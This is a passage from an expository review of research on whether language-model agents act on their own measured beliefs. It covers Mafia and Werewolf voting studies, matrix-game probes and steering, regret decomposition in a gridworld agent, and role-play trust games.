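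Both figures are far above chance, so the rankings help predict votes. But the figures come from different batches of games, so the rise doesn't show that agents got better at acting on their beliefs. The lower chance rate in the later batch means that voters had slightly more players to choose from, so a shorter list of candidates can't explain the rise.

The lower figure also doesn't show that a third of innocent agents ignored their beliefs. If an agent named its favourite suspect 80% of the time and otherwise picked one of three other players at random, both when ranking suspects and when voting, its vote would match its ranking only 65% of the time, even though both came from the same belief. Repeated rankings did agree at the two voting points that Karpov tested, but two points are too few to rule out such noise. Some rankings may also have been out of date, because the parser couldn't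 read every answer and the last readable one may have come before the final arguments.

When MafiaScope asked for the ranking after the vote, the top suspect matched the vote 95.1% of the time, probably because the copy could infer its suspicion from the vote. The agent may instead have settled its view while deciding how to vote, which would make the later ranking more up to date. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by replacing the vote in the copy with a vote for someone else. If the ranking follows the false vote, the agent is inferring its belief from the vote. Until someone runs that test, only answers from before the vote are good evidence that beliefs guide votes.

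Mafia members voted for their top-ranked suspect in 70.0% of 30 votes, about as often as innocent agents did. But they voted for a player they had privately called Mafia only 29.6% of the time (chance 25.2%), compared with 71.2% for innocent agents (chance 41.7%). A Mafia member who answers correctly names its partner, and voting for that partner would bring its own team closer to defeat. Its suspicion ranking therefore seems to measure something other than who it thinks is Mafia, perhaps whom it wants the town to eliminate.

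Karpov concludes that the Mafia won't vote for their partners, but these figures don't quite establish that. About 8 of the 27 votes by Mafia members in this comparison went to a player the voter had called Mafia. If every Mafia member had named only its partner and none had voted for its partner, that number would have been zero. Either some Mafia members did vote for their partner, perhaps to look innocent, or some called innocent players Mafia even in private.

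### Measuring the cost of a mismatch

Counting matches treats a harmless departure from a belief the same as a disastrous one. Game theory offers a finer measure. An agent's *best response* to a belief is the action with the highest expected payoff if the belief is right. The *belief-action gap* is the expected payoff the agent gives up by doing something else:

gap = max over *a*′ of E[*u*(*a*′, *s*)] − E[*u*(*a*, *s*)],

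where *a* is the action the agent took, *u* is the payoff, and both averages run over the hidden state *s* according to the agent's measured belief.

Suppose an agent believes that its opponent will play A with probability 70%. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 2 | 8 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 |
| Agent plays B | 6 | 3 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1 |

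The best response is B. An agent that plays A has a gap of 1.3, and one that plays B 60% of the time has an average gap of 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52.

Small errors in the measured belief often don't change which action is better. B is better whenever the probability of A is above 5/9, or about 56%, so it is still better if the probe reads 60% instead of 70%. The gap also depends on what the agent believes, not on how the opponent actually plays. If the opponent plays A only half the time, A earns 5.0 on average and B earns 4.5, so the agent that played A chose the better action but still acted against its belief.

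Mafia has no table of payoffs for votes, so a researcher would have to estimate how much each elimination changes the team's chance of winning, for example by playing on from that point many times. The estimate would also have to account for how the other players are likely to vote. Otherwise, a sensible vote for a second choice would be counted as a mistake.

### What agents would earn by acting on their beliefs

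*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* applies this idea to 1,000 matrix games with random payoffs. In each game, the researchers decoded the model's belief about how often the opponent plays A and worked out the best response to that belief. This response had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games for Llama, Qwen3 and gpt-oss.

The size of the models' losses is more informative than the 95% figure. The comparison behind that figure uses the probabilities a model gives to both actions, so a model that chooses the right action with 99% probability still earns slightly less than one that always chooses it. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best response to the opponent's true strategy scores 1, Llama's own play scores 0.34 and the best response to its decoded belief scores about 0.98. Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they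 used each model's most likely action instead of its probabilities.

The beliefs that the models stated in words showed the same pattern. This answers one objection to the decoded beliefs, that the probe may have learned information from its training games that the model doesn't have.

But part of the loss is unrelated to beliefs about the opponent. When payoffs are random, A and B are equally likely to be the better reply to an opponent who plays A, and, independently, equally likely to be the better reply to one who plays B. So in half of all such games, one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example prompt, for instance, B earns the model 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B. A model that plays A in this game has failed to compare payoffs, because B is the better move even if the model's belief about the opponent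 is completely wrong. To measure how well models use their beliefs, a study should report separately on games in which the best action depends on the belief.

The calculation also counts only the payoff from the next round. The opponent in these games never changes its strategy, but the prompt tells the model that players may adapt. A model acting on this could give up some payoff now to encourage better play later, and the mismatch would then be strategic.

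Sobotka and colleagues found that a bias towards the action called A explains some of the lost payoff. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when the decoded belief favoured it, but gave B a much lower probability when the belief favoured B. Changing the labels showed that the models preferred the letter A, not the option listed first. A similar preference for a name or a seat could distort votes in Mafia, so researchers should shuffle both before concluding that agents ignore their beliefs.

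The gap is smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in games with two actions but reopened with the addition of a third.

An agent can also act well without holding the belief that the researcher measures. In the games where the model had to work out its opponent's type, the larger models chose the best response most often in the hardest version, although probes identified the type least accurately there. The prompt contained the payoffs and the opponent's past moves, so a model could respond to those moves without working out the type.

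### Changing a belief to see whether the action follows

The payoff comparison shows that the models had useful information but played worse than it allowed. A researcher can test whether a belief influences the move by changing the belief. *Steering* does this by adding numbers to the model's activations while it chooses a move. Sobotka and colleagues multiplied the weights of their belief probe by a factor between 1 and 20 and added the result at the layer the probe had read. In poker, for example, this should make the model's activations more like they would be if an opponent held a high card.

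The researchers then compared the steered play with play in hands where the opponent actually held such a card. In the matrix games, steering brought the models' choices closer to the target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was close to chance. It was also at chance in The Chameleon, but we can conclude little from that because the researchers had to use the untrained method, which was already bad at reading the secret word.

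The 70% figure is evidence that the probe's direction has some influence on moves in matrix games, at least when researchers steer strongly along it. The figure measures how often play shifted the intended way, so it doesn't show that the effect was large.

The model may use its beliefs about other players' cards even though steering failed in poker. It may store a belief in several places, so that changing one of them has little effect. The direction that best predicts a card may also differ from the direction that later layers use. And an opponent who really holds a high card bets differently, so the target play reflects a different betting history as well as a different belief. Steering changes only the activations, and the original bets remain in the model's context.

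Sobotka and colleagues accept that the probe may capture only one part of what drives the action. They argue that this would explain the gap, because the model would contain accurate information but not fully use it in the decision. This is a reasonable use of the term, but it leaves open whether the model holds a belief and acts on it badly or never combines the information into a belief that could guide the action.

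Writing the decoded belief into the prompt is a more direct way to make it available. This changed the models' choices a great deal but didn't reliably improve their payoffs. The models did show less preference for the letter A, choosing B more often when it was the best response. In Mafia, a reminder such as "You think Casey is probably Mafia" might likewise change votes without improving them, because the agent must still work out what the belief implies.

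### A test where the state is known exactly

Hidden-role games make it hard to tell whether an agent chose badly or was uncertain. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, separate the two in a single-agent setting. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves through a small grid of walls and open cells, where it has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid as text, reasons, and then moves left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 of these decisions.

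They used probes to estimate the agent's belief about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also needed to know what the agent wanted, so they inferred the value of each state from the moves the agent chose, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. With both estimates, they could compute how much value a move was expected to lose compared with the best move in each possible state. This expected regret splits into two parts:

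expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information.

The gap is the loss from not choosing the best action given the agent's belief. The value of perfect information is the loss that remains even when the agent chooses that action, because the agent doesn't know the state for certain.

For example, suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in place A or place B. Moving left is worth 10 in A and 0 in B, moving right is worth 0 in A and 10 in B, and moving up is worth 6 in both. The best choice under this belief is up, worth 6. An agent that goes left expects 5, so its gap is 6 − 5 = 1. An agent that knew where it was could always earn 10, so perfect information is worth 10 − 6 = 4. The total regret for going left is therefore 1 + 4 = 5.

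The researchers measured these quantities for a move that the model made without reasoning and for the move it made after reasoning:

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The gap fell by 43%, but the total fell by only 15% because the decoded beliefs became less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more certain.

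This conclusion needs caution because both parts depend on values inferred from the agent's moves. The researchers fitted these values separately before and after reasoning. The values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. If the inferred values barely predict an agent's moves, those moves will look inconsistent with what the agent wants. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because the inferred values fitted the agent better after reasoning.

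The apparent loss of certainty is also doubtful. The probe identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, but the agent could read its position from the grid throughout. The last tokens of the reasoning may just contain less information about position because the agent is by then choosing an action.

A few decisions show a mismatch without any inferred values. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall but correctly answered in a separate call that the way was blocked. No plan would explain these moves, since they leave the agent where it was. But the question may have drawn the agent's attention to a wall it had overlooked when it moved. The three cases were also chosen because they were failures, so they can't show how common the mismatch is.

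### When an agent settles on an action

The same study examines when the decision forms. In each of 1,276 decisions, Okcu and colleagues cut off the reasoning at up to 80 points and made the model choose a move immediately. They call the point after which the preferred move never changes again the *commitment point*. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the text also stated a final choice, the commitment point almost always came first, by a median of 523 tokens.

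The agent changed its preferred move six times on average before it committed to one. The researchers also asked it six questions about the current state of the grid, such as whether there was a wall to the left. Over 682 changes of preferred move, an answer switched between right and wrong only 14 times. The agent was mostly reconsidering what to do about facts it already reported correctly. In Mafia, the facts are uncertain, so beliefs may play a larger part when an agent changes its preferred action.

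A researcher could apply the method to voting by stopping a villager's reasoning at several points and, at each one, asking one copy of the model for an immediate vote and another for a suspicion ranking. If the vote settles on Casey before the ranking does, the villager may be building a case for a choice it has already made. But the researcher can only identify the point where the vote settles in hindsight. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 90%, it had an 8.9% chance of changing its preference later.

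Reasoning written before the commitment point may still affect the move, and text in general strongly influenced it. When the researchers combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model usually preferred the move that the borrowed reasoning had led to. Adding one sentence that endorsed the second-favourite move made that move the favourite every time if the model's probability for its eventual move was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases.

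Steering the activations near the end of the reasoning was much less effective. It produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push of the same size. Yet the researchers could predict from these activations how decided the model was. This is further evidence that being able to read something from activations doesn't mean that steering them will control behaviour.

### Giving Werewolf agents ready-made beliefs

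A program can also track beliefs for an agent. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* tests this in nine-player Werewolf with three werewolves. After each claim, vote or death, hand-written rules update the probability of every role for every player, using only what the agent could know. A summary, such as a list of top suspects, then goes into the agent's context.

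The good side won 39.0% of 200 games with these summaries, compared with 20.5% of 200 games without them that started from the same random seeds. But agents' actions matched the program's top suspect only about 21% of the time.

That low figure combines results from two teams with opposite goals. The program usually ranks a teammate as a werewolf's top suspect, and the werewolf has a strong reason to spare that player. Actions matched the top suspect 9.2% of the time when only werewolves received summaries and 37.0% of the time when only the good side did.

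Even 37% doesn't show that good players failed to act on their own beliefs, because the beliefs used in the comparison came from the program. A villager that has read the whole discussion may have good reason to disagree with a few simple rules. To measure a belief-action gap, the researchers would have to ask each agent privately, after it read the summary, whom it suspected. The paper distinguishes harmful departures from justified and strategic ones, but leaves classifying them at scale to future work.

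It is also unclear why the good side won more often. The good side won 25.3% of games when only its own players received summaries and 31.3% when only the werewolves did. The researchers take this as evidence against the explanation that beliefs help whoever receives them. With 150 games in each group, however, the difference could easily be chance. The prompt without beliefs also kept the instructions about using them, which may have confused those agents. Giving agents shuffled beliefs in the same format would show whether the content matters.

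Counting how often an agent's action matches its top suspect can also miss ways of using a belief. Without summaries, the witch, a player on the good side who can poison someone once per game, used poison in 29 games and hit an innocent player in 22 of them. With summaries, the witch used poison in only 11 games and hit an innocent player in 4. If the summaries caused this change, part of their benefit came from the witch holding back, which counting matches doesn't capture.

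Telling agents more forcefully to follow the top suspect had little effect. Their choices matched the top suspect 28.0% of the time, up from 25.0%. The good side's win rate fell from 41.2% to 36.2%, with 80 games in each condition, a difference within the range of chance. When the top suspect is barely more suspicious than the next player, following the suspect list exactly gains very little.

### Predicting how a character will behave

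A model can also hold beliefs about its own future behaviour. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025), models play a trust game as the first player, who receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The second player receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. Each model plays many characters with different ages, personalities and political views. Before the game, the researchers ask the model how such traits affect the amount a person sends.

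How well the stated beliefs predicted play varied by model. When the researchers asked for amounts in dollars, the median correlation between the predicted and actual order of the groups was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are imprecise because they come from 50 characters and some traits have very few levels. With only two groups, such as citizens and non-citizens, the correlation must be 1 or −1 unless the groups tie.

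Showing a model its own earlier beliefs before it played raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. Altered beliefs that the researchers supplied generally influenced play less than the Llama models' own beliefs did. In multi-round games, most models predicted their own transfers less accurately the further ahead they had to look.

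These mismatches aren't belief-action gaps in the sense used above, because believing that older people are generous doesn't make any particular transfer the best one. But they do suggest a limit on what private questions about plans can show. An agent that says whom it will vote for two rounds from now may forecast poorly, so if it later votes for someone else, it hasn't necessarily lied or changed its mind about who is Mafia.

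### Checking whether actions reveal more than stated beliefs

All the payoff calculations so far require knowing or estimating the agent's goals. Yamin and colleagues avoid this with two tests that work for almost any goals. They apply the tests to the disease probabilities and medical decisions that their models gave in separate contexts.

The first test checks whether the stated probability includes everything the agent knows that matters for its decision. If it does, then among cases with the same stated probability, the agent's action shouldn't help predict whether the claim being judged is true. In Mafia, suppose villagers give Casey a 50% chance of being Mafia in 200 cases and vote for Casey in 100 of them. If Casey turns out to be Mafia in 65 of those 100 cases and in 35 of the other 100, the votes contain information that the stated 50% left out. Adding the vote to the prediction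 would reduce the average squared error from 0.25 to about 0.23.

An agent that gives random probabilities and chooses at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues add a second one. As the agent's stated probability of disease rises, it should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the disease is present. The researchers check whether any fixed set of values could explain the pattern, without assuming which actions are worth more. A Mafia member who votes less often for players it believes are Mafia could therefore pass, because protecting a partner is a consistent goal. Villagers and Mafia members would need separate tests, since they have different goals.

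Across four medical settings, the models' actions revealed information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities did not include. The strongest models' actions revealed little extra information, so their stated beliefs were a fairly good summary of what guided their decisions.

An agent can fail the first test without hiding anything. If its stated probability is noisy, its vote is a second measurement of the same belief and will improve the prediction. A researcher can reduce this problem by averaging several private answers for each case.

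The test could still be useful for agents that stay in character in private. A Mafia member might give its partner the same 30% chance of being Mafia as it gives everyone else. If it then votes for other players but not its partner, its votes over many games will show that it knows its partner is Mafia, even when nobody can read its activations.
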